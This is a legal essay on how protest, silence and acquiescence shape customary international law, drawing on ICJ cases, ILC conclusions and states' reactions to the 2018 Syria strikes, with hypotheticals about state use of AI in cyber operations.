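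A state that discovers spying may keep quiet to conceal how it caught the spies, or because its own service does the same thing abroad. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog post therefore concedes too much when it accepts that a victim's silence can count as acceptance once the spying is no longer secret. The International Law Commission noted that a state may offer other explanations for its inaction. The state must still make its explanation credible, and Azaria reports that international courts have rarely accepted the political and economic reasons that governments give.

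Covert action, unlike espionage, is meant to change something, for example by sabotaging a factory or arming rebels. The target usually feels the effect, but the sponsor hides its role. When the United States secretly had mines laid off Nicaragua in 1984, the mines could not stay hidden for long. The victim can protest, but other states may not know who was responsible. If they stay silent, uncertainty explains their silence at least as well as agreement does.

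### Three facts that may be hidden

Norway's decrees were unusually open, since anyone who read them could see what Norway had done and by what method. After a modern incident, other states may not know that anything happened, who did it, or what technology was used, and each gap limits how far their silence can count as acquiescence.

Suppose a city in state B loses power because an AI system working for state A has broken into the grid's control computers. If B's engineers blame a faulty transformer, no state except A knows about the operation. The other states' silence has no bearing on the law, however long it lasts.

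Suppose instead that the engineers find the intruder's code but cannot trace it. B and other states could still declare that shutting down a civilian grid is unlawful, whoever did it. If they don't, their silence is weak evidence of acceptance, because the intruder may have been a criminal gang, whose conduct does not count as state practice. States also cannot assess a plea of self-defence without knowing who is making it.

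Even after a public accusation, other states may not know who was responsible. If B blames A and A denies it, third states have heard an allegation that they may be unable to check because B will not reveal its intelligence. This problem recurs in studies of how states react to cyber operations. *Fisheries* would support assuming that a third state knew when the proof is public and that state has a strong interest, but it gives little support for assuming that a government knew what only another country's intelligence service could show.

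If A admits the operation but does not say that the AI system chose the target and the moment without human approval, other states can still judge whether A was entitled to cut off the city's power. If they let that pass for long enough, their silence might help show that they accept such operations, but it cannot show that they accept leaving the decision to AI. A protest would not help establish a ban on that either. If B complains only that A violated its sovereignty, it has taken no position on whether AI may make such a decision.

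This third gap is the most troublesome for AI red lines, because many of them concern the means rather than the result. A building destroyed by a missile looks the same whether an officer or a computer program selected it. The acting state and the company that supplied the system hold most of the evidence, and even they may not agree on what the system contributed. After the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the role of AI remained unknown even though the strike was widely reported. The Commission said in its commentary on Conclusion 3 that a failure to protest may be particularly significant where a state is aware of concrete action that immediately harms its interests. For silence to count toward a rule about AI, the state must have been aware of the harm and must also have known, or had good reason to know, that AI was involved in the way the rule forbids.

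An official announcement could give other states that knowledge. If A published a military doctrine allowing AI systems to choose targets without human approval, and repeated it over several years, states with large armed forces and their own AI industries could hardly claim not to know about it. Their silence might then have some legal weight, at least as a response to the doctrine. Newspaper reports citing unnamed officials would be much weaker evidence that other states knew, particularly if A refused to comment.

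Sometimes the facts come out late. If A reveals in 2040 that an AI system ran an operation in 2030 on its own, other states' silence during those ten years has no bearing on the AI question, and their time to respond starts with the disclosure. Their silence after 2040 could in principle count. But by then B may have a different government and better relations with A, and may see little point in reopening an old quarrel, so it could stay silent for reasons unrelated to the law.

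## Protest and what it preserves

The British international lawyer I. C. MacGibbon gave the standard account of protest in a 1953 article, *Some Observations on the Part of Protest in International Law*. He described a protest as a formal objection by which a state makes known that it does not recognise an act as lawful, does not acquiesce in the situation the act has created or threatens to create, and does not intend to give up its own rights. A state can show displeasure by cancelling a visit or recalling its ambassador, but these steps do not express a legal position.

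### What a protest needs

A protest does not need a particular form. States traditionally send a diplomatic note to the acting state, but a speech in the Security Council or a pleading in court also counts.

The content matters more. The protesting state must identify the act or claim it objects to, make clear that it does not accept it as lawful, and communicate this to the other state. Britain's 1911 argument with Norway over the *Lord Roberts* did not count as a protest against Norway's base-lines, because the two governments were arguing about something else. Similarly, a government might object that an air strike killed too many civilians without taking a position on whether the attacker had any right to bomb that country at all.

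The objection must also come from someone who speaks for the state, normally the head of state or government, the foreign minister or an ambassador. The United Nations commentary on the ILC Conclusions gives more weight to statements by senior members of a government than to those by junior officials, and more to considered statements than to remarks made "in the heat of the moment". Companies and campaign groups cannot protest on a state's behalf.

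### Three effects

If state B in the earlier example protests against A's break-in, it keeps its rights. A will find it hard to argue later that B consented or dropped its claim, and B can still ask for compensation. Only states whose rights are at stake get this benefit from protesting.

A protest also deprives A of evidence that other states accept its conduct. If A later argues that states generally tolerate such break-ins, it cannot count B among them. It also cannot count state C, which was not harmed but announced that it did not accept A's legal argument. C's objection counts even if C offers no better account of the law.

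If B or C names the rule that A broke, its protest is evidence for that rule. The United Nations commentary ranks express public statements of this kind as the clearest evidence of opinio juris. A bare "we reserve our rights" protects B's claim and makes it hard to portray B as agreeing, but it is not evidence of what the law is.

### Repeating a protest, and protesting late

How often a state must protest depends on whether the other state repeats its conduct. After a single break-in, one clear objection is probably enough. If state A breaks in every year and state B complains only about the first time, A can start to argue that B no longer objects.

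Lawyers have also disagreed about whether protest alone is enough to preserve a claim. In the 1911 *Chamizal* arbitration, the United States claimed land at El Paso that a shift in the Rio Grande had left on its side of the river, arguing in part that it had held the land undisturbed. The arbitrators rejected that argument because Mexico had repeatedly objected through its diplomats. They did not blame Mexico for stopping at protest, since trying to take the land would have led to violence. Judge Levi Carneiro was more demanding in the ICJ's 1953 case about the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of Channel islets. He thought France should at least have proposed arbitration, and that its failure to do so had weakened its claim.

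The *Chamizal* approach seems better. A rule that required forceful action would favour strong states, and many governments have not agreed to let a court hear their disputes, so an offer to litigate may not lead to a hearing. In its 2018 comments to the International Law Commission, the United States made the related point that a government may believe it has a valid claim but not pursue it, either to avoid straining relations with the other country or for domestic political reasons.

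A late protest achieves less than a prompt one. Britain's protest against the Norwegian lines in 1933 did not undo more than sixty years of silence. But a late protest can still stop further silence from counting against the protesting state, and while a rule is forming, it is evidence that support for the rule is not general. Once the rule exists, a state can't exempt itself by starting to object.

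### The strikes on Syria

On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites in Syria that they linked to the government's chemical weapons programme. They were responding to a suspected chemical attack a week earlier in Douma, near Damascus. Britain estimated that the attack had killed up to 75 people. Syria had not consented to the strikes, the Security Council had not authorised force, and none of the three governments claimed to be acting in self-defence.

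Only Britain published a full legal argument. According to the UK government's *Syria action* (2018), international law exceptionally permits force to relieve overwhelming humanitarian suffering on three conditions: there is convincing and generally accepted evidence of extreme, large-scale distress; there is no practicable alternative if lives are to be saved; and the force is necessary, proportionate and strictly limited to relieving the suffering. Britain argued that Syria was highly likely to use chemical weapons again, that Russia had vetoed action in the Security Council, and that sanctions and a US strike in 2017 had failed to stop the attacks. According to the UK government's *PM statement on Syria* (2018), the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament two days later that Britain had relied on the same criteria in Kosovo. The international lawyer Dapo Akande replied in *Opinion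 of Professor Dapo Akande* that Britain's position did not accurately reflect the law, however often Britain had put it forward.

France was less specific. Its ambassador told the UN Security Council that the strikes were "fully in line with the objectives and values" of the Charter, which "was not designed to protect criminals" (*Threats to international peace and security*, 2018). An appeal to the Charter's values does not identify an exception to its ban on force. The US ambassador, Nikki Haley, called the strikes "justified, legitimate and proportionate" and denied that they were revenge or punishment. Defense Secretary James Mattis said the allies had done what they believed was right under international law, but did not name a rule. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Legal Questions Loom Over Syria Strikes* found that US officials had cited no basis in international law for either the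 2017 or the 2018 strikes. In his letters to Congress, President Trump relied on his powers under the US Constitution.

Russia called an emergency meeting of the Security Council and described the strikes as aggression in violation of the Charter. Outside the Council, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson gave a model protest. The spokesperson named the ban on force as the rule the three states had broken and rejected two possible defences: punishing the use of chemical weapons, and "unilateral humanitarian interference" without the Council's approval.

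The fullest tally of reactions is *Mapping States’ Reactions to the U.S. Strikes Against Syria of April 2018* (2018), from Just Security, an American online journal on law and security. It covers 79 states, including the three that carried out the strikes, and separates political support for the strikes from views on their legality.

| Position taken | States |
|---|---|
| Supported the strikes and defended their legality, at least in part | 3 |
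| Supported the strikes without defending their legality | 33 |
| Supported the strikes and referred to the Charter or similar norms | 3 |
| Took no clear side and gave no legal view | 6 |
| Took no clear side but referred to the Charter or similar norms | 17 |
| Condemned the strikes without mentioning the law | 4 |
| Condemned the strikes and referred to the Charter or similar norms | 1 |
| Condemned the strikes and called them illegal | 12 |

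The states in the first row are the three that fired the missiles, and France and the United States are placed there only provisionally. None of the 36 other governments that supported the strikes defended their legality. Twelve states, including Syria and Russia, called the strikes illegal. No state both supported the strikes and called them illegal, although a state could have done so.

### What the words did and did not concede

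The statements behind these numbers vary widely in how clearly they express a legal view. Cuba clearly objected on legal grounds when it called the strikes a "flagrant violation of the principles of international law", but condemnation alone leaves much doubt about whether a state considered them unlawful. Sudan opposed the strikes because they would complicate matters in the region and harm Syrians, and Morocco because military action makes a political solution harder to find. Both are policy objections that a government could have made even if it thought the strikes were lawful.

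"Regret" is weaker still. Algeria's prime minister could "only regret the strikes" and added that it would have been better to wait for investigators. Just Security classed this as condemnation but acknowledged that it might express mere disappointment.

Several countries friendly to the United States used some form of the word "understand". Belgium showed "understanding for joint action", the Netherlands called the response "understandable", and Ireland's foreign minister could "understand" why the three countries had acted. Diplomats like this word because it lets them support an ally without endorsing the ally's legal case. Sweden was more careful, saying only that it understood "the anger" that the chemical attacks had provoked. Japan said that it understood the measures, but when asked directly about their legitimacy, its foreign minister answered that Japan, as an outsider, could not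 give a legal assessment.

Calls for restraint are the least informative. Indonesia urged all parties to show restraint and respect the Charter, and Brazil asked for full respect for international law, "including banning use of chemical weapons". Either statement could be aimed at the United States, Syria or both.

The exact totals are therefore somewhat uncertain. Namibia described unilateral action as incompatible with the Charter, and Austria's foreign minister called military action without a UN mandate "in principle prohibited". Both are among the 17 uncommitted states, but a reader could fairly add them to the 12 that alleged illegality. Greece and Saint Lucia count as supporters, although their quoted statements support efforts to eliminate chemical weapons and do not mention the strikes. Pakistan's statement is dated 12 April, two days before the missiles landed. These doubts do not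 change the more important result, which is that only two states defended the strikes' legality.

States' statements about the strikes on Syria are better evidence of their legal views than the Security Council's vote, because a state can decline to condemn an act without accepting it as law. Russia proposed a resolution condemning the strikes, and the United Nations' *Following Air Strikes against Suspected Chemical Weapons Sites in Syria, Security Council* records three votes in favour, eight against and four abstentions. Three of the votes against came from the states that carried out the strikes. Ivory Coast also voted against, although its ambassador insisted that the use of force requires the Council's authorisation. Sweden found the text unbalanced but agreed that states must act consistently with the Charter. Equatorial Guinea abstained, although it had called the strikes violations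 of the Charter.

*Striking Grotian Moment*, an article by a legal scholar, treats the three countries as having claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, describes the international response as "overwhelmingly supportive", and suggests that the law may be changing. Political support was broad, but only Britain clearly claimed such a right. Some supporters endorsed the missile strike as punishment, a reason Haley had disowned. Jordan, for example, called it a message that the use of chemical weapons "must be punished". Just Security noted that a significant number of states used language suggesting a reprisal, a forcible response to an earlier wrong. The supporters do not seem to have accepted the same legal rule, if they accepted one at all.

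The protests, by contrast, had some legal effect. Syria preserved its own complaint, and because other states also alleged that the strikes were illegal, no one can say that Britain's theory met no opposition. The states that cited the ban on force also reaffirmed it. *Mapping States' Reactions to the Syria Strikes of April 2018* (Just Security, 2018), an earlier version of the tally, suggests that states' reactions can also help to show whether the parties to the Charter agree on what the treaty means, which is a separate question from whether custom has changed.

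Just Security reviewed 133 states for its update and found statements from 79. It found no recorded reaction from the other 54 and did not review about 60 UN members, so the count does not show what those governments thought.

### Protests made in private

Some of those governments may have objected in private. Israel, the Netherlands and New Zealand raised this possibility when they commented on draft Conclusion 10, which covers failures to react.

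In comments published by the International Law Commission, Israel gave the example of a state that lets foreigners fish in its waters without public complaint. Israel argued that silence alone could not establish the state's legal view, because the state may have political reasons for staying silent or may be protesting confidentially. The Netherlands asked the Commission to address confidential protests in its commentary, and maintained that the lack of a public reaction is not evidence of acceptance when a state has protested confidentially. New Zealand noted that a government may think a confidential reaction more appropriate, but it also supported a version of the test that asks whether the circumstances called for "some official public reaction". That version would give private protests less protection.

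The Dutch position is right about the protesting state's own view. A private note should also preserve the protester's rights against A, since A knows of the objection. The final United Nations commentary leaves room for this result because it allows a state to give other explanations for its inaction, though it describes the relevant silence as a lack of "open objection or protest".

But other governments don't see a private note, so they may take the apparent calm as a sign that the act was acceptable, and some may copy it. The note is also weak support for the existing rule until somebody discloses it, and a court may then want proof that it was sent when the incident happened. A foreign ministry that prefers discretion can reduce these risks by keeping a dated copy, telling a few trusted governments, and publishing its general view of the rule without mentioning the incident.

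### The persistent objector

Even if a state's protests will not stop a new rule from forming, Conclusion 15 lets the state escape the rule as a persistent objector. It must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make its objection known to other states, and maintain it persistently. The United Nations commentary cites states that opposed extending territorial seas to twelve miles. They may have hoped to keep a narrower limit as the general rule, but either way they refused to let others enforce the wider limit against them.

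The exemption is hard to obtain. A state that claims it must prove that it qualifies. It must have made its objection known to other states, so an objection voiced only inside its own government doesn't count, and a private note to one country is risky. It must also object consistently, and it becomes bound if it gives up the objection, expressly or otherwise. If enough states object, they don't need the exemption, because the practice isn't general and no rule forms.

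Governments disagreed most about the word "persistently". In the comments collected by the International Law Commission, the Netherlands declared its own "persistent objection" to the requirement to object persistently. It argued that one clear objection made in time should last until the state's later conduct or statements support the rule. Israel wanted an objection to stand until the state expressly withdrew it. China also thought a state that had objected unequivocally at the right time need not repeat the objection. Belarus considered the requirement burdensome and feared that others would mistake a short silence for agreement.

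The Commission kept the requirement but interpreted it leniently. A state must repeat its objection when its silence could reasonably suggest that it has dropped the objection, but it need not react every time, especially where its position is well known. The 2016 draft's example of when a state must object again was a conference at which other states reaffirm the rule. The United States complained that a state might stay quiet at a conference for many reasons, and the final version omits the example. The compromise is sensible because other states need to know whether an old objection still stands, but a foreign ministry should not have to repeat it at every meeting.

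The doctrine's foundations are also in doubt. Its supporters often cite the *Fisheries* case, in which Norway had opposed the ten-mile rule. But *Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law* points out that the jurist Ian Brownlie read it as a case in which Norway objected later and other states acquiesced. On that reading, Norway owed its success to other states' silence as well as to its own opposition. South Korea called the doctrine one of the most controversial in the theory of customary law, although the Commission found that states and writers widely accept it.

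New Zealand and El Salvador insisted on another limit, that no state can exempt itself from a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, by objecting to it. The Commission left the question open, but the two states' view is persuasive, because the rule that states cannot contract out of these norms would mean little if they could exempt themselves by objecting.

### Stating a view without judging each incident

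A government that does not want to judge every incident can still prevent others from treating its silence as agreement. The simplest way is to reserve its position. When the United States commented on the Commission's draft, it listed its most important concerns and added that its failure to comment on anything else "should not be taken as agreement". The same sentence would work after an incident. It would prevent others from inferring agreement, but it would contribute nothing to the law. If a government attached it to everything, others would eventually stop believing that it had a view to protect.

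States that make a joint statement share any diplomatic backlash. The Commission accepts that states may express their legal views together, so a small country can sign a text that it would hesitate to issue alone. But the signatories have to compromise on the wording. After the Syria strikes the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, called the action "limited, proportionate and necessary". This resembles a legal judgment but does not say that the strikes were lawful, and Japan joined the statement three days after declining to assess their legality. The chair of the African Union's Commission was firmer about the law, insisting that any response respect the Security Council's primacy over the use of force. But the chair heads the organisation's secretariat, so the wording cannot easily be attributed to every member government.

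In national positions on cyber operations, governments go further and set out their view of the law without accusing anyone. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that existing law contains a specific rule of sovereignty for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. France and the Netherlands took the opposite view in 2019, that sovereignty is a rule a cyber operation can break. The United Nations published a collection of fifteen states' positions in 2021, and the African Union adopted a common position in 2024.

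If state A now breaks into computers in France, it will struggle to present a short French silence as agreement that sovereignty does not matter online. The Commission's leniency towards persistent objectors whose position is "already well known" supports this conclusion. However, published positions are often vague about how much damage or interference makes an operation unlawful, and a state that never applies its position to a real case gives others reason to doubt its commitment.

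Mexico tried a collective version of this on the use of force. As an elected member of the Security Council, it convened an informal meeting in February 2021 on self-defence claims under Article 51 of the Charter, and opened it to states outside the Council. A main issue was whether a state may attack an armed group in another country without that country's consent. The United States and Britain defended doing so where the host government is unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. Mexico and Brazil were among the states that rejected this position.

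The meeting could not settle the dispute, and most UN members did not speak. But it let governments that had never answered an individual self-defence letter put their view of the law on record without taking sides in a particular war. A state that rejected the wider doctrine at the meeting has a good answer if someone later cites its silence about one of those letters, though it would be prudent to repeat the objection occasionally.

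## When silence counts as acceptance

After most incidents, most governments neither protest nor reserve their position. Their silence counts as acquiescence only if several conditions are all met. International courts developed these conditions mainly in disputes over ownership of land or sea.

Azaria (2024), in *State Silence as Acceptance*, reported that the share of ICJ decisions that considered a state's silence rose from 26 percent in the 1950s to 84 percent in the 2010s.

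### The conditions

Under Conclusion 10(3), silence can count as acceptance only if the circumstances called for a reaction and states were in a position to react but failed to do so over time. The Commission's commentary in effect adds a fourth condition, since a state can offer another explanation for its inaction.

Silence counts as acceptance only if the circumstances called for a reaction. The other state must have made a definite legal claim that affects the silent state's rights, and must have kept to it. Kenya failed this part of the test at the ICJ in 2021. It argued that Somalia had accepted a maritime boundary along a parallel of latitude by not objecting to it, but Kenya's own legislation and its submission to the UN commission that reviews continental shelf limits contradicted that line. The Court found no compelling evidence that Kenya had maintained its claim consistently enough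 to call for a response.

**The silent state must have been able to react.** It must have known of the claim, or should have known, and nothing else must have prevented it from answering. The clearest obstacle is the collapse of a government. In the same case the Court said it had to take into account the civil war that left Somalia without a fully working administration from 1991 to 2005. The tribunal in a dispute between Eritrea and Yemen reasoned similarly in 1998. Ethiopia, which had ruled Eritrea until the early 1990s, had not found and protested against an agreement while the Ethiopian regime was close to collapse, and the tribunal thought it might be unreasonable to blame Eritrea for this. But the tribunal noted that Eritrea, once independent and at peace, had not protested when an oil company built an airstrip on a disputed island in 1993.

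It is less clear whether poverty or a lack of expertise excuses silence. Azaria infers that it does not from the ICJ's 1962 Temple of Preah Vihear judgment, in which the Court treated Siam's silence about a map as acceptance even though Siam had lacked the technical means to draw the map itself. The Court did not expressly discuss this point, so the judgment is weak support for her inference. She suggests considering a state's limited capacity when deciding whether it should have known of a claim. This would help a small foreign ministry that never noticed the claim, but not one that noticed it and had nobody to draft a reply.

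Treaties sometimes set a deadline for objecting. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that does not object to another's reservation within twelve months of being notified has normally accepted it. General international law has no such deadline and instead gives states a reasonable time to respond. According to Azaria, the length of that time depends on how often the conduct recurs, how important the interests are, how close the two states' relations are, and whether the silent state actually knew of the claim or merely should have known.

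Silence counts as acceptance only when there is no other convincing explanation for it. A state may rebut the inference of acceptance by explaining its silence, but Azaria stresses that the state's explanation has no privileged status, and courts have rarely accepted even good neighbourliness as a reason for silence.

An assessor has to weigh these conditions together, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. If A announces a definite right to break into foreign computers and repeats the claim every year at the UN, and a dozen other states make the same claim, B will probably know about it and has good reason to answer soon. But if B never knew of the claim and had no reason to know, its silence can't count as acceptance, however long it lasts.

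### A map and a fishing bank

The temple of Preah Vihear stands on a promontory on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. A 1904 treaty between Siam (now Thailand) and France, which controlled Cambodia, set the border along the watershed and left its exact course to a joint commission. Siam asked French officers to draw the maps, and one of the eleven they finished in 1907 placed the whole promontory in Cambodia. The joint commission had stopped working by then and never approved the maps, so the International Court of Justice (1962) accepted that the Preah Vihear map had no binding force at first.

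The Court held that Siam's response to the map made it binding. France delivered fifty sets of the map series to the Siamese government in 1908. The interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French minister in Bangkok and asked for fifteen more copies for provincial governors. Nobody in the government objected. The judges concluded that Siam had acquiesced, because anyone who disagreed with the map should have said so within a reasonable period.

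Thailand then passed up several more chances to object. Its own survey in 1934 and 1935 convinced it that the map departed from the watershed, yet in 1937 its survey department produced another map showing the temple in Cambodia. That year Thailand also signed a treaty with France that confirmed the existing borders. In 1947 Thailand complained about many places along the frontier to a conciliation commission in Washington, but not about Preah Vihear. France sent four notes in 1949 and 1950, first asking about Thai keepers at the temple and then asserting sovereignty over it, and received no reply. Thailand first questioned the map in 1958.

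The most striking episode was in 1930, when Prince Damrong, by then president of the Royal Institute of Siam, visited the temple on an archaeological tour. A French official received him with the French flag flying. The International Court of Justice said that this "demanded a reaction" and that "Thailand did nothing."

The Court rejected all of Thailand's excuses. Thailand said that only minor officials had seen the maps in 1908, but two ministers had seen them, and the Court added that a government which shows such documents only to junior staff does so at its own risk. Thailand said it had been mistaken about the watershed, but the map showed the line so plainly north of the promontory that nobody examining it could have missed this. Thailand also argued that it had no need to object because it had held the temple all along. The judges replied that the acts of local officials could not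 outweigh the central government's consistent attitude. Finally, Thailand said it had used the map in Washington in 1947 because no other was as convenient, but the Court held that it could have used the map and reserved its position.

The Court awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three. Azaria reads the judgment to mean that two years of silence can be enough for acceptance, because the judges found that Siam had already accepted the map in 1908 and 1909. But Siam also acted in those years, when one of its ministers asked for extra copies of the map. The Court's second ground, close to estoppel, was that Thailand had enjoyed a stable frontier under the 1904 treaty for fifty years while France relied on Thailand's acceptance of the map. The case is therefore not safe authority for a general two-year rule.

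In the Gulf of Maine case, five years of silence did not count as acceptance. Canada and the United States both claimed part of Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground off their Atlantic coasts. In 1964 Canada began issuing permits to explore for oil and gas on its side of a median line. The United States did not formally protest until November 1969, and Canada argued that it had by then accepted the line. The summary of the International Court of Justice's *Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary in the Gulf of Maine Area* (1984) records that a chamber of the Court fixed its own boundary by four votes to one. The judges thought the United States had perhaps been imprudent to keep quiet, but its silence was too short and its conduct too unclear to amount to acceptance.

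Canada had also relied on a 1965 letter about the permits from an official in the US Interior Department. The chamber refused to treat a letter on a technical matter from an official at that level as the US government's position on its maritime boundary. In the Preah Vihear judgment, Thailand could not excuse itself by blaming junior officials, but those officials had received another state's claim, and a government is responsible for how it handles the claims it receives. The official in Washington was supposed to have given up his own state's claim, which an official cannot do without authority.

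### Two disputes over small islands

Pedra Branca is a small island at the eastern entrance to the Singapore Strait, where Britain completed a lighthouse in 1851. The ICJ found in 2008 that the island had originally belonged to the Sultanate of Johor, now part of Malaysia. In 1953 the colonial authorities in Singapore asked about the island's status, and Johor's acting state secretary replied that Johor did not claim ownership. Malaysia did not protest when Singapore later investigated shipwrecks nearby, controlled visits to the island, including visits by Malaysian officials, and installed military communications equipment there in 1977. In 1979 Malaysia published a map claiming the island, and Singapore objected in February 1980.

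The Court held by twelve votes to four that sovereignty had passed to Singapore by 1980. It said that "silence may also speak", but only when another state's conduct calls for a response. It also said that states' conduct can transfer territory only if it does so clearly and without any doubt. The judges rejected Malaysia's argument that the acting state secretary had no authority to write the 1953 letter. Malaysia also said it had not known about the military equipment. The Court could not determine what Malaysia had known, so it treated the installation as evidence of how Singapore saw its own rights, not as a claim that Malaysia had left unanswered.

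The most recent case, the International Court of Justice's *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), concerned three uninhabited islets in Corisco Bay, off Central Africa. The largest, Mbanié, covers about 0.07 square kilometres at high tide, according to the Court's summary. Equatorial Guinea claimed the islets as Spain's successor. Gabon, a former French colony, relied mainly on a document supposedly signed in 1974, but the Court found that it was not a binding treaty. The Court then had to decide whether Spain had shown continuous authority over the islets without opposition from other states.

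The full judgment of the International Court of Justice (2025) traces how France responded to Spain's claim to Mbanié. In 1895 a Spanish governor claimed the island for Spain and protested against French activity in the bay. France replied that it had no plan to set up a post on the island, and did not claim any right to it. In 1908 Spain ordered officials to occupy Mbanié, raise a flag and build houses, and the Court had no evidence that France objected. In 1955, after a dispute over a beacon that France was building on one of the islets, the French foreign minister wrote to a colleague that Spain had occupied Mbanié several times in fifty years "without protest or alternate occupation by us". Equatorial Guinea, which became independent in 1968, described the islets as its territory in a 1970 decree that the UN circulated to all members. The Court had no evidence that Gabon objected.

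Gabon argued that France had objected by making competing claims before 1900, but the Court found no evidence of such claims. Gabon also said that in the beacon affair each colonial power had believed it owned the islets, and both had preferred a practical arrangement to a quarrel. The French government's own letters contradicted this account, though diplomats could plausibly have behaved that way. The Court upheld Equatorial Guinea's title by thirteen votes to two.

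On the mainland, the same judges refused to infer acceptance from the behaviour of the same two colonial powers. Spain had run schools and courts, taken censuses and enforced criminal law in towns south of the border set by a 1900 treaty. Equatorial Guinea argued that this showed both governments had approved a new line. But France had protested. In 1927, for example, its governor in Gabon complained of "encroachments" on certain villages. French internal papers also treated the area as French. The International Court of Justice concluded that France had never approved the change.

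In the passages about the islets, the Court wrote of "acceptance" and of authority that was "uncontested", but did not use the word acquiescence. The judgment is therefore better evidence of how judges reason from silence than of the formal test for acquiescence. As in the Preah Vihear and Pedra Branca cases, the losing side's government or its predecessor had done more than stay silent. Prince Damrong asked for more maps in Preah Vihear, a Johor official disclaimed ownership in Pedra Branca, and French officials acknowledged Spanish sovereignty in this case. None of these cases shows that silence alone would have been enough.

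### Real consent or a reasonable inference

Thailand may never have believed the temple was Cambodian. The International Court of Justice reasoned that in 1930 Siam (now Thailand) either did not think it had title or had decided not to assert it, "which again means that she accepted the French claim". On this reasoning, a government that stays silent while secretly keeping a claim in reserve has accepted the other side's claim just as much as one that agrees with it.

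Legal writers disagree about why silence can have legal effects. Kopela's *The Legal Value of Silence as State Conduct* describes two views. Voluntarists hold that silence has these effects because it expresses what the silent state wants. Objectivists hold that the effects come from the impression silence makes on other states, whatever the silent state intended, and justify this by good faith or the need for legal certainty. The International Law Commission met the same problem in its work on states' unilateral declarations, and acknowledged in 2006 that it is often hard to tell whether legal effects come from a state's expressed intention or from the expectations its conduct has raised.

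Courts draw on both theories. The phrase "silence may also speak" suggests that the silent state is sending a message. In the Gulf of Maine case, the chamber focused instead on the other state, defining acquiescence as tacit recognition through conduct "which the other party may interpret as consent". In the 2025 judgment the Court used French internal letters to find acceptance on the islets and to rule it out on the mainland. On a strictly objective view these letters should have mattered little, since Spain could not read them at the time. Akehurst took this view of custom, arguing that what counts is what a state says or does not say in public.

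Azaria takes a middle position, calling acquiescence a "presumption of acceptance". Under a presumption, a decision-maker who knows one fact treats another as true. Here, if a state stayed silent under the required conditions, the decision-maker presumes that it accepted. Judges and government lawyers must decide what the law is without waiting for certainty about what a silent state thought, and the presumption lets them do so. Unlike a legal fiction, which always conflicts with reality, a presumption may well be true. It also differs from estoppel, where the other side concedes that the silent state may not have agreed but argues that the state can no longer say so.

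Azaria gives two reasons for presuming that silence means acceptance rather than opposition. The first is that states are usually quick to protest when a clear claim threatens their rights, so a state that says nothing probably accepts the claim. In the *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court similarly thought it unlikely that France would have failed to protest when an Italian court prosecuted over an earlier collision, if France had considered the prosecution unlawful. The second is that wrongly presuming acceptance does less harm than wrongly presuming opposition. Courts presume an accused person innocent partly because they would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Presuming acceptance will likewise sometimes misread a silent state, but it makes relations between states more predictable and gives international law a way to develop.

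For Azaria, acquiescence is nevertheless an exception. Silence by default means nothing, and the strict conditions are there to reduce the number of mistakes.

The argument from probability is the weaker of the two. Azaria supports it with older writings and a few judgments, but does not count how often silent states agreed. Her research group has since surveyed government legal advisers anonymously about eleven possible non-legal reasons for silence. Azaria reported that respondents had experienced all eleven to varying degrees, although nobody from the UN's Asia-Pacific group had replied. The survey does not show how often each reason applies when all the conditions for acquiescence are met. But its results make it hard to assume that silence usually means agreement, especially for states that an incident has not harmed.

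### Lauterpacht and MacGibbon

The modern test is strict largely because of a disagreement in the 1950s. In 1950, only five years after Truman's proclamation, Hersch Lauterpacht argued that coastal states' rights over the continental shelf were already customary law. His reasons were that no existing rule forbade the claims, that the two leading maritime powers, the United States and Britain, had made them publicly and repeatedly, and that nobody had protested. In his view, states had a "duty to protest" because they could not be allowed to play "fast and loose" with one another in a system where courts often could not settle the matter. He also thought that the passage of time mattered less for custom than in other contexts.

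MacGibbon, who had written about protest in 1953, argued in a 1954 article that lawyers should interpret acquiescence restrictively. In his view, a state's silence counts against it only if it needed to react to preserve a right and knew, or should have known, of the other state's acts. He applied this idea to custom in a 1957 article.

Azaria sides with MacGibbon and criticises Lauterpacht for ignoring that smaller and weaker states would inevitably stay silent in most such cases. The criticism is fair, because if the most powerful states can start a rule by announcing it, and everyone else has a duty to object, whether a state stays silent will depend mostly on the size of its foreign ministry. Lauterpacht's argument works best on his own example, since the claim was definite and public, and other governments soon copied it. Even there, the 1951 Abu Dhabi arbitration showed that an impartial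 lawyer could still doubt that the rule existed.

The word "duty" also causes confusion, because a state that fails to protest does not break international law and owes no compensation for its silence. In her 2026 address, Azaria used the German term *Obliegenheit* for this kind of expectation, which a state can ignore without breaching an obligation, though doing so still has consequences. This keeps the sound part of Lauterpacht's argument, that states need to be able to rely on one another's reactions.

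MacGibbon also thought that silence works best as evidence for a right that other states only have to tolerate, such as a coastal state's right to drill on its continental shelf. Where a rule requires other states to do something, tolerance is not enough, and they may have to show by their conduct that they think themselves obliged. For prohibitions, he thought it reasonable to emphasise opinio juris, though he accepted that acquiescence could also explain why they bind. Wood did not adopt this distinction in his proposals for the Commission, and Conclusion 10(3) applies to every kind of rule.

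### From two states to all of them

The ICJ's cases on silence apply only partly to general custom. Azaria pointed out that most involve two states arguing over territory, on facts from the nineteenth or early twentieth century. A rule of general custom, by contrast, binds nearly all of the more than 190 states that now exist.

When France stayed silent about Mbanié, it accepted at most that one island was Spanish, not a general rule about how states acquire islands. Silence can support custom only if it shows acceptance of a general rule. If state A breaks into state B's computers, an onlooker's silence would have to show acceptance of a rule that also lets state C break into state D's. A government that would let one intrusion pass might not want such a rule.

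In a boundary dispute, one state's silence can also settle the matter. If Thailand accepted the map, the border was fixed. In customary law, a silent state's acceptance is one piece of evidence among many, and the practice must still be general. Anyone who argues that a hundred silent governments have accepted a rule should in principle apply the test to each one. Many would fail it because they had no particular interest in the incident. A boundary claim usually threatens an identifiable state, but it is much less clear which states should react to a claim about a duty owed to everyone.

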